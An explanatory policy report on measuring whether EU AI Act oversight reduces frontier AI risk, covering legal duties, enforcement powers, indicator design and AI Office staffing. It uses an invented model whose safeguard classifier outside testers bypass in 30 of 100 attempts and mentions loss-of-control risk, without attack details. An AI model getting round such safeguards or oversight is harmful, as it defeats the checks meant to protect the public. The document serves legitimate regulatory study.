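# How to tell whether EU AI Act oversight reduces frontier AI risk

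## What the Act requires of frontier developers and how it is supposed to lower risk

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. A shorter part concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build many of those products. Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier AI, carry extra safety duties. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce them. (The Act's word for a developer is "provider".)

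The extra duties are meant to reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission's list of such harms, reproduced in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Nobody can measure these risks directly, so any claim that the Act has lowered them has to rest on indicators, meaning observable facts that serve as evidence about the risks. Most of the available indicators are by-products of the Act's own procedures.

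### Which models the safety duties cover

The safety duties apply to any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (consolidated text as of 27 July 2026), a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", as measured by appropriate technical tests and benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. In deciding, it can consider the model's evaluated capabilities, number of users, scalability and access to tools.

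In practice, the Act classifies models largely by the computation used to train them. It presumes that a model has high impact capabilities when its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer can estimate training compute before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a proxy for what the model can do. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and that the developer of a model above it can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also move the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, so the number of supervised models can change from year to year without any change in the models.

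The Act covers developers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets that phrase broadly to include downloads, cloud services, access through an API (an interface through which other software calls the model) and some internal uses, such as running a process essential to a service for others.

### The four duties and the Code of Practice

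Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties, which WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, includes in its checklist for developers:

- evaluate the model;
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks it poses;
- track and report serious incidents;
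- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

The duties in Article 55 are broad, and it doesn't specify how many tests are enough or what level of risk is too high. The detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is a voluntary tool, and developers who sign it can show compliance with the Act by adhering to it. Developers who don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance some other way. Most of the developers concerned have signed. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk.

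Two documents are central to that chapter. The safety framework (in full, the Safety and Security Framework) is a standing document for the whole company. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists its contents. A signatory defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and estimates when they will pass the highest tier they have reached. It describes the safeguards for each tier, names who is responsible, and sets the points in development at which it will run lighter tests. It must leave a safety margin for what its tests may have missed, for instance because testers did not draw out all of the model's capabilities or because users may find a way around the safeguards. The signatory must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the threshold, and at least two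 weeks before launch. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or a marked change in capabilities.

The Model Report covers a single model. The signatory records which risks it identified, how it tested for them, what outside evaluators found, which safeguards it chose and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must send the report to the AI Office before releasing the model, and it updates the report as the risks change. Other commitments in the chapter supply information for these two documents: monitoring after release, free access for independent evaluators (including to versions with few safeguards), protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports, which are due within days in the most serious cases.

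No model needs the AI Office's approval before release, whereas a company cannot sell a new drug in the EU until a public authority has authorised it. Under the Code, a signatory may go ahead only if the systemic risks are acceptable, but the signatory itself writes and applies the criteria. The AI Office can read a Model Report and object before launch, but the signatory does not have to wait for its answer. Much of the oversight therefore depends on what the AI Office can do after launch.

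### The powers, from a conversation to a recall

The least formal instrument is a technical compliance dialogue, in which the AI Office and a developer discuss the developer's practices. The European Commission calls these dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and says formal powers are available when dialogue is not enough. Christoph (2026) describes three escalating formal powers, backed by fines, in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

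*Article 91* in the European Commission's consolidated text lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and a deadline.

*Article 92* in the European Commission's text allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance or to investigate systemic risk, after consulting the AI Board, where the member states sit. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model through APIs or other technical means, including source code. The AI Office can test for compliance only if the information gathered under Article 91 has proved insufficient. The article sets no such condition for investigating systemic risk, so the AI Office can start testing without first requesting information.

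Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. A developer can avoid such a request by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

Article 93 lets the Commission request that developers comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set general documentation duties and require developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. This compliance clause omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A formal request for stronger safeguards would therefore be evidence that the AI Office had tested the model, or had experts test it, and that the results were bad. The Commission can also fine a developer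 for breaching Article 55, and the only condition for requesting a model's withdrawal is that it be necessary and appropriate.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Article 101* in the European Commission's text applies that maximum to every ground it lists: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a corrective measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. He also notes that 3% is lower than the 6% maximum under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the 4% maximum under its data protection law. The Commission can fine developers only for intentional or negligent infringements, and they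 have a right to be heard first. The Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The dates, and what the 2026 Omnibus changed

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that developers placed on the market on or after that date, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so for about ten more months a gap in an older model's documentation is not necessarily a breach.

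The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before enforcement began. Press coverage of a "delayed" AI Act refers to this law, which postpones obligations for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as recruitment and AI built into regulated products. The main obligations for these systems now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. WSGR Data Advisor finds that the law did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models, and the consolidated versions of Articles 51, 91, 92, 93 and 101 are not marked as amended.

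The Omnibus widened the AI Office's job. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group, as well as AI systems integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Omnibus also added Articles 75a to 75d, which include daily penalties for continuing breaches. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*, these penalties fall on operators under Article 75(1), the provision on AI systems, so *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, is misleading when it presents the new articles as powers over model developers. A company that sells a chatbot running on its own model therefore answers to the AI Office for the model under Articles 91 to 93 and for the chatbot under the new articles. The European Parliament's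 summary of the law says the Commission is to give the AI Office adequate staff, money and technical resources for this larger job.

### How oversight could lead to less harm

For the Act to lower risk, the AI Office first needs staff and powers, and has to use them to oversee particular developers. Those developers then have to change what they do, the changes have to make their models safer, and the safer models have to lead to less harm than there would otherwise have been. Evaluators of public programmes classify indicators by their place in such a chain: inputs, outputs, outcomes and impacts. Outcomes here cover both changes in developers' practice and improvements in model safety, since a developer can change its practice without making its models safer.

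| Link | Indicator type | What an observer could count |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and powers | Input | Specialists at the AI Office able to judge a Model Report |
| Supervisory acts | Output | Requests for information, evaluations, corrective measures |
| Changed developer practice | Outcome | Tests added or releases postponed after a supervisory act |
| Safer models | Outcome | Share of attempts that get past the safeguards when testers repeat a test |
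| Less harm | Impact | Serious incidents and the damage they cause |

Tern is a hypothetical model trained with 4 × 10^25 floating-point operations, a figure also invented for this example. Its developer notifies the Commission, confirms a safety framework and submits a Model Report. Tern turns out to be good at breaking into common business software. The developer adds a classifier, a second model that screens users' requests and blocks the dangerous ones. The developer then judges the remaining risk acceptable and puts Tern on sale in the EU.

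A security specialist at the AI Office reads the report and sees that the developer's testers spent only two days trying to get past the classifier. She asks the developer about it in a dialogue and gets a vague reply. If the AI Office has no such specialist, or she has a dozen other reports waiting, no one follows up, even though the office still has all its powers under the Act. A headcount might not show this problem, since it doesn't distinguish security engineers from lawyers.

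The Commission requests the test logs. The logs contain little detail, so the AI Office has outside experts evaluate Tern, who get past the classifier in 30 of 100 attempts. The Commission then requests stronger safeguards. Instead of requesting the logs, it could have asked only whether the Model Report contained every required heading, which would also have appeared in the statistics as one request for information. Christoph worries about this outcome, in which the framework produces paperwork that satisfies the law but no safety information anyone can act on.

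Suppose the developer now retrains the classifier and gives its testers a month before each future release. That would change its practice, whereas rewriting the chapter on testing and leaving the product alone would change only a document. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. The developer might also have already planned the month of testing because a large customer insisted on it. The improvement would still follow the Commission's request, but the Act would not have caused it.

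The experts repeat their test and now succeed in 4 of 100 attempts, so Tern is safer on this measure. The improvement may be smaller against people who try other methods, because the developer knew which tricks the experts had used. Tern was also on sale with the weaker classifier throughout the months the procedure took.

The last link is the hardest to observe. Criminals whom Tern's new classifier stops may switch to a model that anyone can download and run without safeguards, leaving the damage to European companies unchanged. If attacks fall, it may be because software makers fixed the flaws Tern was good at finding. A year without any attack traced to Tern could mean that the classifier worked, that investigators failed to trace the attacks, or that nobody tried.

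## What separates evidence of lower risk from evidence of compliance

A complete Model Report is weak evidence that the Act reduces risk, as is a year without any attack traced to Tern, the hypothetical model. Both a developer that tested its model thoroughly and one that tested it carelessly but hired good lawyers would submit a complete report. An indicator is useful to the extent that it would differ between those two developers.

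### Four tests for an indicator

An indicator is valid if it rises and falls with the risk itself. The share of attempts in which experts get past Tern's classifier is a reasonably valid indicator for cyber misuse, since a criminal would have to get past the same classifier. The length of Tern's Model Report is not a valid indicator of that risk. A valid indicator can still cover too little. For example, a measure of Tern's cyber safeguards doesn't show whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Zhu (2026) acknowledges in *Silent Revision* that the silent revision rate, the share of material changes to a safety framework that the developer's own account does not identify, has such a limit. The rate helps readers judge whether they can rely on a published promise to run a safety test, but not whether the test detects danger.

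Attributing a change to the Act requires asking what would have happened without it. The existence of safety frameworks is weak evidence of the Act's effect, because most of them would probably remain if the EU repealed it. Zhu counts twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where companies made voluntary safety commitments, and California now requires large developers to publish one. A change is easier to credit to the Act if it closely follows a specific request from the AI Office, especially if the developer had earlier declined to make that change.

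An indicator resists gaming if it stays informative after developers learn that someone is tracking it. Hours spent on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, might be a good sign of care if nobody tracks them. Once the AI Office does, a developer can double the figure by having junior staff repeat easy attacks. The rate at which outside experts succeed in making the model misbehave is harder to manipulate, though a developer can still train its classifier against the attacks it expects.

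Observability is whether people outside the developer and the AI Office can see the indicator. Signatories send their Model Reports and unredacted frameworks to the AI Office, not to the public. The final text of the Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, 2026) requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on binding commitments and non-compliance under its new powers over AI systems, including the names of the companies and any penalties. That duty covers only Articles 75b and 75c, so it doesn't extend to a request for information or a corrective measure aimed at a model.

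Making an indicator easier to see often makes it easier to game. If the AI Office published the attacks its experts used on Tern, other researchers could check the result, but the developer could block those attacks and no others. If the AI Office kept them secret, it could reuse them on the next model, but outsiders would have to take the result on trust. As a compromise, it could publish the success rate and testing conditions but withhold the attacks. *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a minimum standard for disclosing those conditions: who tested the model, under what constraints, for how long and with what access.

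### Why compliance can be hollow

Compliance is hollow when a company's documents satisfy a rule but its work doesn't change. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how this can happen without any plan to deceive. They argued that organisations need legitimacy and earn it partly by adopting the departments, plans and procedures that outsiders expect. These often fit the actual work badly, so following them to the letter would make an organisation less efficient, but openly rejecting them would lose it support. The organisation therefore decouples its formal structure from its work. It displays the expected structure, lets staff work as they see fit, and avoids inspections that would expose the gap.

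In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power studied how auditing spread through British public life. Auditors often can't examine work directly, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. In a hospital, they might check that there is a procedure for reviewing mistakes without learning whether the surgeons operate well. Such an audit reassures outsiders even when the work is poor.

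Power saw two ways auditing can go wrong. An organisation may set up a separate layer of staff and files to satisfy the auditors, which is decoupling again. Or the demands of the audit may reshape the work itself, so that people do whatever is easiest to document, which he called colonisation. At an AI developer, colonisation might mean that engineers replace an open-ended search for unknown dangers with a standard benchmark because its score is easier to document. The Act would then have changed the developer's practice for the worse.

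The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law. Any link between hours of red-teaming and lower risk would tend to break down in the same way once the AI Office began to count those hours.

All of this could happen under the Code of Practice, because signatories judge their models by criteria they wrote themselves. If the AI Office has too few engineers, it could end up checking only whether a Model Report has the right headings, much as the auditors Power described checked systems of control.

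A gap between documents and practice can also have a more innocent cause. Zhu contrasts decoupling with structural secrecy, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a specialised organisation, each group sees its own small departures from the rules, but nobody sees their combined effect. Structural secrecy would leave gaps of every kind in a developer's account of itself, whereas decoupling would make unfavourable changes harder to see than favourable ones. An observer who can tell favourable changes from unfavourable ones therefore has some way to tell which is at work. Better record-keeping should help against structural secrecy but not against decoupling, because the records would still not show what the developer does in practice.

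### How documentation can change conduct

Writing a plan can also change what a company does. To complete its safety framework, Tern's developer has to decide in advance what test result would be bad enough to delay a launch, and who makes that decision. An engineer who later wants a delay can point to the framework, and a manager who overrules her has to explain why, a discussion the company might not otherwise have had.

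Researchers call rules of this type management-based regulation. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). The regulator requires companies to study their own risks and plan how to control them, rather than requiring a technology, such as a chimney filter, or a result, such as a maximum level of pollution. Many food producers, for example, must identify the points where contamination could enter, set controls there and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer argued that the approach suits industries in which companies differ widely and the regulator can't easily measure results. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. The regulator still has to make sure that companies plan seriously and follow their plans.

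Lori Bennear tested the approach in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), using data on about 31,000 factories across the US. Fourteen states had adopted management-based rules on toxic chemicals and pollution prevention. Bennear found that factories under these rules cut their toxic releases by more than other factories and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

This is good evidence that planning rules can do more than produce plans, but it transfers imperfectly to frontier AI. Bennear could measure the outcome in pounds of chemicals and use states without such rules as a comparison group. Frontier risk has no agreed unit, and the Act covers every developer that places a sufficiently powerful model on the EU market, which leaves no obvious comparison group. The factories also reported their own releases, so part of the fall may have been a change in reporting.

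Even a serious plan will be wrong in places, and Christoph describes how the Act could help find the errors. Evaluations would produce claims about risk, Model Reports would let others check those claims, and incident reports would reveal which were mistaken, so that developers could correct their tests. Aviation and pharmaceutical safety already use incident databases in this way. But he noted in February 2026 that the infrastructure for feeding pooled incident data back into the tests did not yet exist.

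A developer that complies only on paper can thus produce the same documents as one that has changed its practices. The difference appears when following those documents becomes inconvenient. Suppose a test result should delay Tern's launch under the developer's own framework. Launching on schedule anyway would show that the framework was for display, while a delay would show that it had affected the product, though not necessarily because of the Act.

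### How much one observation should change an estimate

Bayes' rule can put such reasoning into numbers. It starts from a prior probability that the Act works, which here means that frontier AI is materially less risky than it would be without the Act. For each new observation, one estimates how probable it would be if the Act works and if it doesn't, then divides the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the observation shouldn't change the estimate of whether the Act works, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the estimate should change. All the probabilities that follow are invented.

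Take a prior of 0.4, and suppose the AI Office requests no corrective measure in its first year of enforcement. An effective AI Office might well request none, because it could settle problems in dialogue, so the probability is 0.7 if the Act works. An ineffective one would very probably request none either, so it is 0.9 if the Act doesn't work. The new estimate is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.28 / 0.82 ≈ 0.34.

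A year without a corrective measure is therefore only weak evidence that the Act isn't working. Early enforcement of the Digital Services Act supports this view. Christoph says the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he believes the platforms began to take compliance more seriously.

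Now suppose the AI Office sends back a Model Report and the developer adds a safeguard before release. This has probability 0.5 if the Act works, since even an effective AI Office might see no such case in a given year. If the Act doesn't work, the probability is 0.05, because a developer that treats the report as paperwork would revise only the report. The estimate rises to 0.20 / 0.23, or about 0.87. This result depends heavily on the 0.05. If it were 0.15, the estimate would be 0.69.

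| Invented observation | Probability if the Act works | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate (from 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrective measure in year one | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| AI Office returns a report and the developer adds a safeguard | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.87 |
| The same, but developers hold safeguards back so that they can "add" them | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.53 |
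| No returned report leads to a safeguard, and the public would have heard of any that did | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| The public hears of no such case, but would hear of only one in five | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.38 |

An indicator that fails on validity, attribution or gaming has a likelihood ratio close to 1. In the table, gaming cuts the ratio from 10 to 1.7. Poor observability mainly weakens the evidence from an absence of published successes. If the public hears of one success in five whether or not the Act works, a published success is still ten times as probable when the Act works (0.1 against 0.01), but outsiders can learn very little from the lack of one.

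A long list of weak indicators also adds little evidence when they all come from the same source. Suppose a developer publishes ten documents, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. If the documents were independent evidence, they would raise the estimate from 0.40 to 0.63. But if the same compliance team wrote all ten to the same template, they count for little more than one, and the estimate should rise only to about 0.42.

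### What the EU has committed itself to evaluate

*Article 112* in the European Commission's text requires the Commission to evaluate the Act at fixed dates. The Omnibus did not change these dates, because the European Parliament and Council's text amends Articles 111 and 113 but not Article 112. Four of these evaluations are relevant to the oversight of frontier AI.

| Due | What the Commission has to evaluate |
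|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 | How the AI Office functions, and whether it needs more powers or resources |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether amendments could make supervision and governance more effective |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole, including the structure of enforcement and the possible need for an EU agency |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement over the first years of application |

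These evaluations mostly cover inputs and outputs, the early steps in getting from staff and powers to less harm. The governance reports, due every four years, must pay particular attention to the resources of national authorities, the fines member states impose, the technical standards adopted and the number of companies entering the market. Little of this concerns frontier developers, whom the Commission supervises and fines itself. Article 112 also requires a review of voluntary "codes of conduct", but these concern AI systems outside the high-risk category, so they don't include the Code of Practice.

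Article 112 requires the AI Office to develop a method for evaluating "risk levels", to help decide what to add to the Act's lists of high-risk uses, prohibited practices and systems with extra transparency duties. General-purpose models with systemic risk are on none of these lists. When the Commission proposes amendments, it must also take into account the effect of AI systems on health, safety and fundamental rights. This requirement allows the Commission to consider evidence of harm but doesn't specify how to measure harm.

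The Commission's general rules for evaluating EU law are more demanding. The European Commission's Better Regulation Guidelines of 2021 require every evaluation to cover at least five criteria:

- effectiveness, or whether the law met its objectives;
- efficiency, or whether the costs were proportionate to the benefits;
- relevance to current and emerging needs;
- coherence with other EU measures and international agreements;
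- EU added value, or what the law achieved beyond what member states could have achieved alone.

Effectiveness is the evaluation criterion closest to the question of risk. Evaluators have to compare the law's intended results with what happened and consider why, which is the test of attribution. But they judge success against the law's own objectives, and Article 1 of the Act lists improving the internal market, promoting trustworthy AI and supporting innovation as well as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Evaluators could reasonably find progress on most of these without measuring frontier risk. The EU added value criterion compares EU action with what member states would have done separately. Few people expect that the 27 states would otherwise have supervised frontier developers, so voluntary commitments and Californian law are a more useful comparison.

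Independence is also a problem. The Guidelines call for independent and objective judgement, but the department responsible for a law leads its evaluation, so the Commission will be assessing one of its own offices. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board chooses which draft evaluations to review, and the department may proceed even after a negative opinion. The Commission must publish that opinion with the final report, so outsiders can at least see the criticism.

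The Guidelines also recommend waiting for at least three years of reasonably full data. Counting from the start of enforcement in August 2026, the 2028 reports will have at most two years of data, and the 2029 report is due on the day the third year ends. Only the 2031 report is due later than that. The Guidelines may change before any of these reports are due. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) announced changes to them in April, but the revision was still pending in late August, according to *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society* (2026) from the EEB, a network of environmental groups.

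Neither Article 112 nor the Guidelines contain a measure of frontier risk. The Guidelines do require points of comparison, and for Tern one would be the experts' success rate of 30 in 100 before the developer retrained the classifier. Article 112 doesn't require anyone to record such figures for real models. By 2029 developers will have withdrawn many of the models now on sale, so an evaluator may be unable to test how well their safeguards worked in 2026.

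## Assessments of the AI Office's readiness

The AI Office needs staff who can run such a test, or judge one that others ran, before anyone will record a figure like Tern's 30 in 100. Observers can check for these staff early, because staffing figures come out long before any change in developers' practice. Think tanks, politicians and journalists have followed the office's growth since 2024, and most think the office is too small. The Commission has responded with its own figures.

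### Who thinks the office is too small

Pour Demain, a Swiss-founded think tank that works on AI policy in Brussels, made the most specific recommendation. Christoph reports that it found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission says the office's safety unit has just over 40 people, so reaching 160 in four years would take growth of about 41% a year. The comparison is rough because some staff in the office's compliance unit would presumably also count towards the 160.

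Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the office to hire more people sooner. In December 2024, he argued that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, a news report from about September 2025. According to an opinion article in the European Business Review, even the 80 extra staff promised in December 2023 would not have been enough, and the office's headcount seemed to include people working on international coordination and AI for societal good, which have little to do with enforcing the Act.

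Christoph calls the office significantly under-resourced for its mandate. He compares it with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, which had a larger staff and could draw on years of experience with competition law.

These assessments are all judgements rather than scores, though Pour Demain and Voss attach a staffing target to theirs. By contrast, the World Health Organization rates national medicines regulators on more than 250 detailed indicators and assigns each regulator a maturity level from 1 to 4. Other assessors can check such a rating and later see whether the regulator has improved. Readers can use a target of 160 staff to see how far the office has to grow, but not what it could do with 80.

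The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, would be a more neutral judge than a think tank or a politician. Its May 2024 special report on AI covered public investment and the coordination of national plans, and it came out before the AI Office began work.

Several of the critics also campaign for stronger enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from Pour Demain, The Future Society and the French AI safety centre CeSIA. The three organisations want the EU to use all its powers over frontier developers, including fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties rely on self-declaration. Uuk himself leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from AI, and Transformer quotes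 him calling the slow hiring "concerning". Transformer discloses that the institute donates to its publisher.

This makes the critics' verdicts weaker evidence, though they may still be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaigning group has a 95% chance of calling the office too small if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Its verdict should then raise an even-odds estimate that the office is too small only from 50% to 54%. Criticism from the Commission's own side should count for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports complaints within the EU in October 2026 about the pace and resourcing of enforcement, including from an ally of Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. The facts that campaigners cite, such as headcounts and vacancies, are also stronger evidence than their conclusions, because others can check them.

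### The staffing figures since 2024

The Commission's own staffing plans are a useful yardstick because it had no incentive to inflate them and then fall short. In May 2024 the Commission expected the office to open on 16 June with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). More than a year later, Transformer found that the office had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of 2025, which would have brought the total to about 160.

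As Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in mid-2026 that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Most of these had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Virkkunen was replying to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. His question followed revelations about Mythos, an Anthropic model with dangerous cyberattack capabilities.

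| Date | Whole office | Safety staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (plan for June) | More than 140 | No figure | Law Society of Ireland |
| About September 2025 | More than 125 | No figure | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | No figure | 36 in the "evaluation unit" | Stan |
| 31 July 2026 | 38 additional | No figure | McNeil |

The office thus took about two years to report the staff size the Commission had expected on its first day, and in mid-2026 it seems to have had fewer than the 160 staff it had planned for the end of 2025. These shortfalls are approximate because all the totals are given as "more than" a number. The figures for safety staff also differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36, while Virkkunen had given over 40. People may have left, or the two may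 have counted different groups.

Two days before enforcement began, the Commission announced more staff for the AI Office. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that the office was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. Their start date is less clear. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission was still recruiting at about the same time. Nair, on the news site Forkast, mentions about 40 contract posts for technology specialists, lawyers and operations staff, with an application deadline of 8 September 2026. If these are the same posts, as the number suggests, the new staff were not yet at work when enforcement began on 2 August. However, Forkast is a weak source, and Nair's figure of about 165 for the enlarged office looks like the old total of 125 plus 40.

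Not all the new staff will supervise frontier models. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes an earlier plan to hire 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement of the Act and partly to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. The centralising reform, the Omnibus, gave the office AI systems to supervise as well as models. The 38 posts may be what remains of that plan. If so, they mainly cover the office's added work, and the number of staff per frontier model may hardly have changed.

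If all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people, half of what Pour Demain recommends for 2030. The Act does not specify a number of staff. Its amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu says the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on the EU's annual budget negotiations.

### The comparison with the UK

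The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced models, is the obvious comparison for the AI Office. It opened in 2023, a year before the AI Office. Transformer reports that AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. AISI began with £100 million, almost two and a half times the AI Office's €46.5 million at the exchange rates Transformer uses. Transformer takes both funding figures from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

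Total headcount probably understates the gap. If most of the AI Office's roughly 40 safety staff are technical, the safety unit has between 21 and 40 technical people, and AISI had two to four times as many a year earlier. Other parts of the AI Office also employ technical staff. The office recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, but Transformer doesn't report how many joined the safety unit.

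The two bodies have different jobs, though. AISI has no law like the AI Act to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on research and testing. The AI Office has to publish guidance, answer companies' questions and build cases that would survive a challenge in the EU's Court of Justice, and much of that work needs lawyers. The AI Office can also now compel a developer to give it access, which AISI can't do. The comparison shows that a European government can assemble a much larger technical team within about two years, but not how large a team the Act needs.

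### Why hiring has been slow

Pay is one obstacle to hiring technical staff. In 2025 the AI Office advertised jobs paying the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading developers can easily earn seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, told Transformer that such salaries would be considered good in almost any other sector. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales. Britain's AISI has been able to pay more than the country's civil service usually does.

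The Commission's hiring procedures take several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applicants must be EU citizens, whereas AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. There is also pressure to balance the 27 EU nationalities, which Baneth thinks is an implicit political wish rather than a written rule. Siddhi Pal of interface, a European think tank on technology policy, doubts that money alone would solve the problem. She says few European citizens have the necessary skills, and those who do often move to the US or to cities such as London and Paris.

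The office has still attracted some strong people. Its early safety staff included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. But at least two people left for AISI in 2025. At the time of Transformer's report, the safety unit had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed nine months earlier. The staff total of 125 does not reveal these vacancies.

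### Borrowed experts and borrowed machines

The AI Office's largest resource beyond its own staff is the scientific panel, whose members it can appoint to evaluate a model. Foxxelabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape* reports that the Commission appointed 60 members for two-year terms beginning in June 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Sixty experts would more than double the safety unit's headcount, but panel members advise alongside their other work. The panel also supports national authorities when they ask, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

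The office can also buy help. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with evaluating models, including for chemical and biological risks, cyber offence and loss of control. Christoph worries that few people outside the developers are qualified to do this work. The AI Office, AISI and the developers may all recruit from the same small group, in which case a contract would move expertise around without adding to it.

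Virkkunen's reply also mentioned help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos. National authorities are less likely to have staff to spare. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* quotes Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, as saying that "most member states are almost broke" and reports him saying that they are losing technical experts to companies.

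Evaluators also need somewhere to run the model. The German trade site etailment, citing the technology publisher Heise, reports that the Commission is working on its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' information. The Commission says it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, but it gave no details, including which versions of their models were involved.

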